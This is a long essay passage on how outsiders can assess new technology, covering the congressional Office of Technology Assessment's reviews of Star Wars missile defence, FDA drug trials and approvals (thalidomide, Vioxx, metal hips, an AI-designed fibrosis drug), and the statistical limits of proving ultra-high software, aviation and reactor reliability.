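The findings on survivability are probably the best part of the report. The staff thought that by the mid-1990s the Soviet Union could have large numbers of nuclear-armed rockets for destroying satellites, which would badly damage a first-phase system. SDI officials replied that they could protect the satellites well enough. But neither they nor their contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries had comparable defences in orbit, where whoever fired first at the other's satellites might win. Congress had asked about this kind of enemy. The staff also asked repeatedly for an analysis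 of space mines, satellites that trail another satellite and explode on command, and concluded that nobody had done an adequate one. The office did not need to know how to build a laser to find these important gaps in the inventors' work.

On software, the staff saw a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. They defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of 90% or more of the system's performance, and a significant probability as one large enough to take seriously. Large programs such as those behind the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only through years of use, but this system's software had to work the first time. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail, a stronger claim than the office had made.

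SDI officials answered that the armed forces had fielded the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing either completely. This is a reasonable point, and the office itself observed that both superpowers relied on nuclear missile forces they had never tested in operation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed decentralising control of the battle so that programmers could write smaller and simpler programs. That would help with complexity, but the first-phase design already had hundreds of satellites acting largely on their own, and the office listed programming them among the hardest software tasks.

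In 1990 GAO's *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing* reported that Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for large numbers of small orbiting interceptors that could operate independently, had "radically changed" the design. The auditors warned that any decision in 1993 to deploy the first phase would be premature. By 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the Clinton administration ended the SDI and turned to ground-based defences. Nobody built the system that the office had assessed, so nobody knows whether its software would have failed.

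### A panel of people who built lasers

The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, ran its own study with a panel that had much more design expertise. The panel's members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and several university physics departments. One co-chair, Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, had invented the carbon dioxide laser. The panel studied only directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) and left cost, software and arms control largely to others.

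This allowed Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, to quantify the gaps. One family of chemical lasers had passed 200 kilowatts and needed at least a hundred times more power. Another had reached 5 kilowatts and needed at least a hundred thousand times more. Excimer lasers, which produce pulses of ultraviolet light, had managed about 10 kilojoules in a pulse and needed at least 100 megajoules, ten thousand times more. The physicists' conclusion was more guarded than Carter's. They said that nobody yet had the information to decide whether the gaps could be closed, and that getting it would take "a decade or more" of intensive research.

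The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which managed the programme, liked most of the report. Its *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) called the technical chapters valuable and promised to measure progress against them. It objected to the estimate of a decade because, it said, nothing in those chapters supported a timetable. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* made the same complaint. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory went further and disputed ten technical points. Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study* includes the co-chairs' answer to each one.

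The complaint about the decade seems fair. A person who builds lasers can say that the best one delivers a ten-thousandth of the required energy, but that figure doesn't show how long the next tenfold improvement will take. Design expertise gave the panel measurements that even the programme's managers wanted to use, but it helped much less with the forecast.

The 1988 report contains a similar timetable, in which more money might allow the programme to determine by the mid-to-late 1990s whether beam weapons were feasible. The two panels overlapped, so this is not independent confirmation. Robert Clem of Sandia and Jeremiah Sullivan of the University of Illinois sat on both. Charles Townes, one of the three outsiders who had backed Carter's paper, helped to review the physicists' study. Few people understood these weapons, and anyone setting up a panel had to recruit from among them.

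### Lie detectors, and the problem of keeping score

The office's work was easier when others had already done the tests. In 1983, while the Reagan administration was planning to use polygraphs, or lie detectors, more widely on federal employees, the office's staff reviewed the research on whether the machines work. They found some evidence for using the polygraph in criminal investigations, where an examiner questions suspects about a particular event, but very little for using it to screen employees. They also pointed out that if very few of the people tested are guilty, most of those who fail may be innocent. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors on staff and job applicants. The review gave supporters of the ban good evidence, but it is hard to say how much it influenced anyone, since the law came five years later and exempted the government, whose plans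 had prompted the study.

The office's accuracy is harder still to assess. The Congressional Research Service describes the office's strengths and weaknesses mainly through the opinions of politicians, former staff and outside commentators. Some of the praise is unconvincing. In the office's final annual report, Amo Houghton, the last chairman of its board, credits its studies of 1985 to 1990 with making clear that the collapse of the centrally planned economies was inevitable. But in the 1988 missile-defence report, the staff discussed how the Soviet Union would respond to American defences after 2000, and projected the contest as far as 2015. The Soviet Union dissolved less than four years after the report, though the staff were not entirely to blame, because Congress had told them to assume a capable enemy.

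Measuring how often the office was right would mean going through its 750 documents, picking out every judgement that events could contradict, and counting how many held up. Any claim that the office was usually right or usually wrong needs such a count, which prizes, tributes and accusations of bias don't provide.

### The case against the office, and its closure

The most common complaint was that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". Defenders answered that the staff also gave briefings and testimony, at the busiest times more than once a week, and that the reports stayed useful for years. The office reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, though the report was still useful partly because people had not fully acted on its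 warnings. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on colleagues' complaints that the studies were mediocre and mostly gathered dust in a warehouse.

Conservatives also thought the office was biased, and their main example was its work on missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that it had been "obsessed" with discrediting Reagan's plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, replied years later that the staff could see the technology wouldn't work as claimed and said so. Even Warner thought the office's quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies, and he aimed most of his criticism at papers that hadn't gone through them.

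The critics' claims of bias don't explain the closure very well. Orrin Hatch had asked the Senate's ethics committee to investigate the office in 1984, and Ted Stevens had said he worried that Gibbons might bring about its destruction by taking on such partisan issues. Yet in 1995 both men, who were Republicans, put their names to amendments to save it. Both had served on its board, which may have made them loyal but certainly gave them a close view of the office.

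Opponents of the office won by arguing that it duplicated the work of other bodies. Republicans had just won control of Congress, had promised a smaller government and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, who managed the relevant spending bill in the House, conceded that the office had "done a good job" but said that the Congressional Research Service, the GAO and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that the GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that the Research Service was busy with members' day-to-day questions. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, later added that the National Academies look for a consensus and then tell Congress what to do, but many members would prefer to see the options and choose for themselves. Houghton proposed moving most of the analysts to the Research Service and cutting their budget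 from $22 million to $15 million, but Congress did not enact the plan. The office closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for that purpose in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### Successors, and what advice cannot do

The GAO slowly took over part of the work. In 2002 it tried the method on border uses of biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. The National Academies gathered 35 outside experts for that assessment over two meetings. By the end of 2019 the GAO had produced 16 technology assessments, while the old office had often finished more than that in a single year. Earlier in 2019, at Congress's direction, it had set up a science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140, almost exactly the old office's cap on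 permanent staff. Other countries had copied the idea while Washington still favoured it. Houghton lists Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden among those that adapted the American model, along with the European Community.

An office of this kind can do a good deal to vet technology it did not build. If its panel includes both contractors and critics, and both review the draft, it will hear about most of the assumptions that either side would rather leave unexamined. But it depends on others for the facts. The office's board could subpoena documents, but only those that existed. When the staff found that nobody had properly analysed space mines, they could only publish that finding, and the programme could continue without the analysis. A drug regulator, by contrast, can refuse to approve a drug until the company completes a missing study.

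## Testing what an invention does: drugs and medical devices

The missing study is usually a randomised trial, which measures a drug's effects on patients and can be run without a theory of how the drug works. Doctors have for decades given lithium for bipolar disorder, paracetamol for pain and gases for anaesthesia, though pharmacologists still disagree about how each works. A regulator that required an explanation would have had to reject all three.

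### How a trial can replace an explanation

A trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Suppose 200 people join. A computer picks 100 of them at random to take the drug, and the rest take a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. A month later, 60 people in the drug group and 40 in the placebo group have recovered. If the drug did nothing, the same 100 people would have recovered whichever pill they took, and the computer happened to put 60 of them in the drug group. Fewer than one in a hundred random splits would produce a gap of 20 or more in either direction, so luck is a poor explanation.

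That calculation uses no chemistry, but it depends on the random split. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might give it to younger or fitter patients, who would have done better anyway. Random assignment also tends to even out differences that nobody has thought of, which partly answers Wentworth's complaint that outsiders don't know which questions to ask.

In the 1940s two researchers reported fewer miscarriages among women who took diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone. *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk* points out that they did not choose their comparison group at random or blind the study (keep patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug). Without blinding, hope may lead patients to report feeling better and doctors to believe them. A better trial found no benefit in 1953, but doctors kept prescribing the hormone,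 and between 5 and 10 million women took it. The FDA banned its use in pregnancy in 1971, after physicians reported a rare cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it.

The company also has to name the trial's endpoint, the outcome that will decide success, before it sees any results. If it could instead measure 20 unrelated outcomes and count any that passed the usual 5% test, a useless drug would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of passing on at least one.

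Trials come in phases, so that few people face the early risks. In Phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in a modest number of patients, and in Phase 3 they test the drug on hundreds or thousands. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, it has one chance in 1,600 of passing two.

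### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug was a German sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined its dozen or so medical reviewers a month earlier. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey said that her supervisors gave it to her because she was a beginner and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The law required only evidence of safety. If the reviewers raised no objection within sixty days, the company could start selling the drug.

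Kelsey and the two colleagues who reviewed the chemistry and the animal studies all found gaps. The clinical evidence was about thirty doctors' reports, many of them "more testimonials than scientific studies". Animals had survived enormous doses, but the pharmacologist noted that they absorbed the drug poorly, which might be the only reason it looked so safe. Kelsey's husband, another pharmacologist, read part of the application. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes his criticism of its "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon" and of its claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, which he said could be claimed of no other substance. Kelsey asked for better studies because Merrell had not shown that the drug was safe. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) makes clear that she did not yet think it dangerous.

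Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients whose hands and feet tingled painfully after long use of thalidomide. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but hadn't mentioned it to her in several telephone calls. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, nine months of it might harm a fetus. Doctors were then learning that fetuses and newborns cannot clear some drugs as adults do. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to do a longer study and offered to put a warning on the label.

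Kelsey gave this account years later, but she had already mentioned the "possible effect on a fetus" in a memo dated 26 September 1961, which KevinMD's *how one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) reprints. The memo also records that Murray wanted the drug on sale by Christmas. That September, Merrell had brought in its own investigators to complain about the delay. According to Kelsey, they stopped criticizing when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

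Nobody was keeping count of problems in pregnancy among people who took thalidomide, though Murray argued that with so many users, any problem would have come to light. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that an employee of the German manufacturer gave samples to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug's official launch. Later a German doctor, H. Weicker, noticed a rise in deformed limbs and wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen it too. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any cases. Weicker could have made a good comparison between a country with the drug and a country without it, but he had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale across the United States, so he concluded that it could not be the cause.

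On 30 November 1961 Murray telephoned to say the German company was withdrawing thalidomide. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised. Her objections had been "on theoretical grounds", and she had not been thinking of missing limbs in particular. Companies had sold the drug in 46 countries, and *Thalidomide-Revisited* puts the number of affected children at over 10,000.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, so more of the usual animal tests might not have helped her. She could not have known what the drug would do, but she could tell that Merrell didn't know either, and the law allowed her to refuse the drug for that reason.

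Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide at the FDA prevented its sale in the United States, but Merrell still gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors in what it called clinical trials. It told many of them that they need not bother much about records. The FDA learned of this only after the drug's withdrawal. It traced about seventeen affected children in the United States. Roughly half of their mothers had obtained the drug overseas.

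In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to show the FDA why a drug was safe enough to test before they gave it to people, and doctors to obtain patients' consent. Approval also required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. This last rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. Kelsey went on to run a unit that visited investigators and compared their records with what companies had submitted. Some records were very poor and some investigators had made up results, which even skilled statisticians at headquarters might have missed.

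The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against its use in pregnancy. In 2010, researchers in Japan identified the protein through which it damages limbs.

### Drugs that nobody had shown to work

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. These numbered more than 3,400, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, and the agency had far too few staff to review them. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to do a first assessment. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how the Academy divided 180 specialists into 30 panels. Two panels handled about 300 cardiovascular products.

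The panels reviewed existing evidence and ran no trials of their own. They graded each claim on the label from "effective" through "probably" and "possibly" effective to "ineffective". The FDA later wrote in its regulations that the evidence was generally poor. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided.

So about 31% of the drugs failed, which is probably the best available measure of what happens when a regulator checks safety and leaves efficacy to the market. A drug failed if it lacked substantial evidence of efficacy, so some of those that failed may have worked. Doctors had prescribed them for years and had seen patients get better, but without a comparison group they had no good way to tell which patients would have got better anyway.

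Removing a drug also took longer than approving one, and the drug could stay on the market while its case was open. The FDA's list of unfinished cases still includes Donnatal, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, under a docket number from 1975.

### Harms that a trial is too small to find

Trials are much better at showing benefits than at ruling out rare harms. If a harm strikes a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible after a trial with no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

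(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. If ten million people then took the drug, up to 10,000 of them could be injured. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients with no cases. The rule also assumes that the harm appears during the trial and that somebody recognises it.

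About 5,000 patients had taken Merck's painkiller Vioxx in trials by the time the FDA approved it in 1999. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it affected no more than about 1 patient in 1,700. But the rule was of little use for the heart attacks and strokes that Vioxx caused, because some patients have these anyway. Reviewers needed to detect a higher rate among patients taking Vioxx than among those not taking it, which is harder than noticing a harm that only the drug causes.

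The difference became clear in 2004, in a Merck trial of 2,586 people that tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on placebo. The difference is about seven extra events per 1,000 patients each year, around twelve times the limit that the rule of three would have suggested. A trial would need around 3,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size in one year. Many of the trials before approval had lasted only weeks or months.

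In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis had already found four times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, though this estimate assumes that the risks found in trials applied to patients across the country.

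Vioxx was an extreme case, but late discoveries are common. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of nearly twelve years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one later safety event. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites this result as evidence of a systematic pattern of safety failures. That seems too harsh a verdict on the approvals, because only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and a drug with a new warning may still be worth taking. The other events were 61 new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 59 other safety alerts.

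Drugs are usually withdrawn on the basis of case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients, rather than trials. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that 71% of the withdrawals it examined rested on such reports.

### Hips cleared by resemblance

Many medical devices reach American patients without a trial of this kind. Under a 1976 law, the maker of a moderate-risk device can ask the FDA to clear it as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The FDA then mainly checks whether the new device is similar enough to the old one, and pays much less attention to how patients fare with it.

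DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip, in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup, came to market this way. As the parts rubbed together, they could shed cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. Figures from the joint registry for England and Wales suggested that around one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

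Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced the ASR XL's claimed ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the ancestors were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. Each step may have looked reasonable to the reviewer who approved it, but small differences add up. If every new device can differ by 5% from the one before, the tenth in line can differ by 55% from the first. The method also relies on the ancestor having been good.

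There are sensible reasons to accept equivalence instead of requiring a trial. A syringe with a slightly different grip doesn't need a year-long trial, and surgeons can hardly be blinded to which hip they are implanting. But to judge equivalence, a reviewer must already know which differences matter, whereas a trial can reveal a difference that nobody expected to matter. In 2016 the FDA decided that metal-on-metal total hips would need full applications with their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

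### What waiting costs

Bigger and longer trials would catch more harms like Vioxx's, but patients would wait longer for the drugs that work. The economist Sam Peltzman made this complaint in a 1973 study of the 1962 law. The number of new drugs had fallen from about forty a year before the law to about sixteen afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law, found little sign that the later drugs were any better, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

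*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) quotes a 1983 survey by Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, which found that the research did not generally support dismissing the missing drugs as no great loss on the grounds that so many old ones had failed the efficacy review. The paper adds that approval costs much the same however few people need a drug, so the rules do most damage to the treatment of rare diseases.

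A better reply is that Peltzman compared the years before and after the law without a control group. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas used Britain, which had brought in milder controls, as a comparison. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so something other than American law was making drugs harder to find. That leaves a further twofold fall in the United States, and the law plausibly caused a good part of it.

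The same type of drug can provide evidence both for and against slow approval. William Wardell, a pharmacologist and a leading critic of slow drug approval in the United States, estimated in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug then available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged patients' eyes, blinding some of them, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Wardell was still right about beta-blockers, the type of drug practolol belonged to. Others saved the lives of people who had had heart attacks, but the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981.

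Defenders of the FDA also point to the risks of approving drugs quickly. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approvals with more safety problems later. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept a stand-in for the benefit patients want, such as a shrinking tumour or, for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, less plaque in the brain. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* counted 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Only two left the market for safety reasons, and someone dying of cancer might well accept that level of risk.

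The strength of the complaint about delay therefore depends on the disease and on how likely the drug is to work. Only about one in six drugs that enter human trials are approved. Some of the others are dropped for reasons unrelated to their merits, but patients who could skip the wait would more often than not be taking a drug that was never shown to be safe and effective. Still, Peltzman's critics have not shown that the harm from delay is small, and it can hardly be small for a disease that kills within a few years.

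### A drug designed with AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, one such disease, scars the lungs, and median survival is about two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to identify TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring, as a target, and then to design a molecule that blocks it, now called rentosertib. Getting from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

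Since then rentosertib has gone through the same phases as any other drug. A Phase 1 trial gave 78 healthy people either the drug or a placebo. A Phase 2 trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for twelve weeks. Those on the highest single daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the placebo group's average fell by 20.3 millilitres. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients and the trial was designed mainly to test safety, so the result does not establish that the drug works.

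The Phase 3 trial is meant to settle that. Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in September 2026 and plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors will know who is getting the drug. The people who judge the results won't need to understand how the software chose TNIK or designed the molecule, just as Kelsey's successors don't need to understand how lithium works.

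Even if all 320 patients took rentosertib and none suffered a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be about 1 in 107, by the rule of three. Some patients will be on placebo, so the rate that could go undetected is higher. Designing drugs faster with software cannot shorten the trial much, because doctors would still need a year to find out what a year of treatment does. Insilico has already named 31 candidates across its programmes, and each one that reaches Phase 3 will need its own patients.

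## What tests cannot show

Aviation regulators want far stronger assurance than a trial of 320 patients can give. They expect a computer whose failure could bring down an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, and they want to know this before the aircraft carries passengers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, and an airliner has many such systems.

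### Three billion hours

If failures occur at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours of operation as it does to patients. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours of operation without a failure. A single unit running day and night would take about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years, and a single failure in that time would lengthen the test.

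Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA for a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that at this rate a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units, though few budgets allow for more than ten units.

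The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test resembles real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that all the units share one design. If the rate varies, the tester needs more hours. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which applies the same formula to space habitats, warns that pooling hours from different designs does not give the stated bound. After a design change, such as a programmer's fix for a fault, only another long run without failures can show that the change did not introduce a worse fault.

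Littlewood and Strigini also state the result without using confidence levels. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a machine and watches it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). A machine that has run for a billion hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another billion.

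### Shortcuts

Testers have tried to avoid the wait by removing bugs one at a time and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli did this with a program whose failure rate had dropped steeply over its first six fixes. If the trend held, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

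Another idea for getting high reliability from ordinary programs is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the computers vote. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testers also cannot confirm that the versions are independent enough. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, that would be a hundred times too often, but a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

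The calculation allows one exception, for systems that act rarely. If a system acts only once a day, and a tester can simulate each occasion in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes about 16 months. An emergency shutdown system might come close to these conditions. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so simulating them at that speed would save no time.

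### Whether the limit has eased

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still stood. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator and the program that checks the output. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's proposed EPR reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands. They also argued that the limit on what can be shown depends on the system and on what else people know about it, rejecting a popular reading of their work in which no software can ever be shown to beat some fixed figure.

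To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often than American drivers, about once in 100 million miles, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) converts this to 100 cars driving continuously for twelve and a half years. Prior knowledge can shorten the test. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that 69 million miles would be enough for someone already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. That is a quarter of the distance, but most of the confidence would come from the prior belief rather than the road test, and a regulator would have to ask what justified that belief.

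Some recorded miles are also less informative than others. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Even assessors who try to treat such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

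The argument for a design's safety may itself contain a mistake. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in ten million flights, while the other 10% crash once in a hundred. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model then faces a risk of up to

0.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 1 in 1,000.

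Almost all of this comes from the second term, so proving a far smaller number for the good models would hardly change it. The figures are invented and much too pessimistic for real airliners, since a model that crashed once in a hundred flights would be noticed within days. But the structure of the calculation is sound, and it shows why a regulator should want a second argument that limits the damage if the first is wrong.

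Western aviation regulators have dealt with the difficulty by asking manufacturers to show that they followed good practice, according to Bishop and colleagues. The regulators don't ask for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Littlewood and Strigini called this an "insufficient method of certification", and by their own standard they were right. Yet system failures very rarely cause airliners to crash.

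### How airliners earned their record

The sociologist John Downer writes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that certification officially consists of testing the parts and multiplying their probabilities of failure. If each of two engines has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is one in 100 million. But the failures aren't always independent, because birds fly in flocks and a flock can stop both engines. Engineers test an engine against birds by firing freshly killed ones into it from a cannon, because thawed birds have lost moisture. They still argue over how many birds to use, of what kind and at what speed. Small doubts like these matter a great deal when someone claims to know a risk to within one in a billion, though they hardly matter for most machines.

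Downer argues that regulators really rely on service history, the record of how a design or similar designs have performed in use. They look at how reliable earlier airliners have been, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new one to be about as reliable. This works only if manufacturers change little between models. Boeing and Airbus had strong commercial reasons to adopt electronic flight controls and composite materials, which save weight and therefore fuel, but they waited until air forces had used both for decades.

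Accident investigations can reveal flaws that tests miss. After the Comet, an early British jet, broke up in flight in the 1950s, investigators traced the cracks to stress at the corners of its windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such specific lessons are useful only while new aircraft resemble old ones, so a manufacturer that abandoned the familiar design would also lose much of what the industry had learned from its accidents.

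Downer's test case is Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, alloys, landing gear and a nose that moved. It had one fatal crash, in 2000, and Downer calls it an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary airliners. His evidence is weaker than this suggests, because one crash in some 50,000 flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one in 9,000 and one in two million. But that wide range also shows how little anyone knew about Concorde's safety. Before the crash, its record of no fatal crashes could rule out only a rate worse than about one in 17,000 flights.

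Some historians of engineering think that sociologists exaggerate the gap between tests and reality. Walter Vincenti argued that engineers seek what is useful and are seldom hindered by philosophical doubts, and Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most technology, but it doesn't resolve the problem for a machine that must work essentially all of the time. A more difficult objection comes from Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers regarded Boeing's move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. He may be right, but if he can count any successful change as small, his theory becomes hard to refute.

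Littlewood and Strigini's earlier work suggests another weakness, which is that nobody has a good measure of how similar two designs are, especially in software, where a small change can have large effects. Even a long run of successes justifies only limited confidence in the next model. If ten successive models had all met the target, an observer with no other knowledge should give the eleventh a chance of meeting it of (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92%. Service history can therefore explain much of the confidence people have in a new airliner, but it cannot justify a figure of one in a billion before that airliner has flown.

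### Why reactors are different

Downer wrote partly in answer to a manager in Chinese infrastructure, who had argued that engineers can learn to build safe reactors because they learned to build safe airliners. About 400 commercial reactors were running in 2011. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only a tenth of the number needed. Reactors also vary far more than airliners do. They use different coolants, belong to different generations, and have features suited to the earthquakes or floods of a particular site. The industry therefore has fewer lessons to learn from, and a lesson from one reactor may not apply to another.

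France built 34 reactors to one broad design, the sort of stability Downer admires, but running them all for forty years would yield only about 12 million hours, far short of a billion. The billion-hour standard may be the wrong one, though. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, which 400 reactors could demonstrate in about 75 years without an accident. But the estimates Downer cites put the actual rate of serious meltdowns at roughly one in 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts replied that those plants were unlike others. Downer answers that, if so, the accident-free years of unlike plants can't count in the industry's favour either.

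Downer concludes that governments should plan for the possibility of meltdowns, for instance when they decide how far to evacuate or whether to put several reactors on one site. This seems right even if he underrates the reactors' safety, because a good evacuation plan works whether or not the safety calculation was correct.

### Designs with no close ancestor

A new kind of machine has no service history to draw on, so its reviewers have to accept a weaker claim at first. Bishop and colleagues recommend starting with a few units and adding more as experience accumulates. Under Littlewood and Strigini's simple formula, a company whose cars have driven nine million miles without a fatal crash has a 90% chance of driving another million without one. If 100 cars each cover 30,000 miles a year, that 90% figure covers the next four months. If the company expands to 1,000 cars, it covers only twelve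 days, even though each car is no more dangerous than before.

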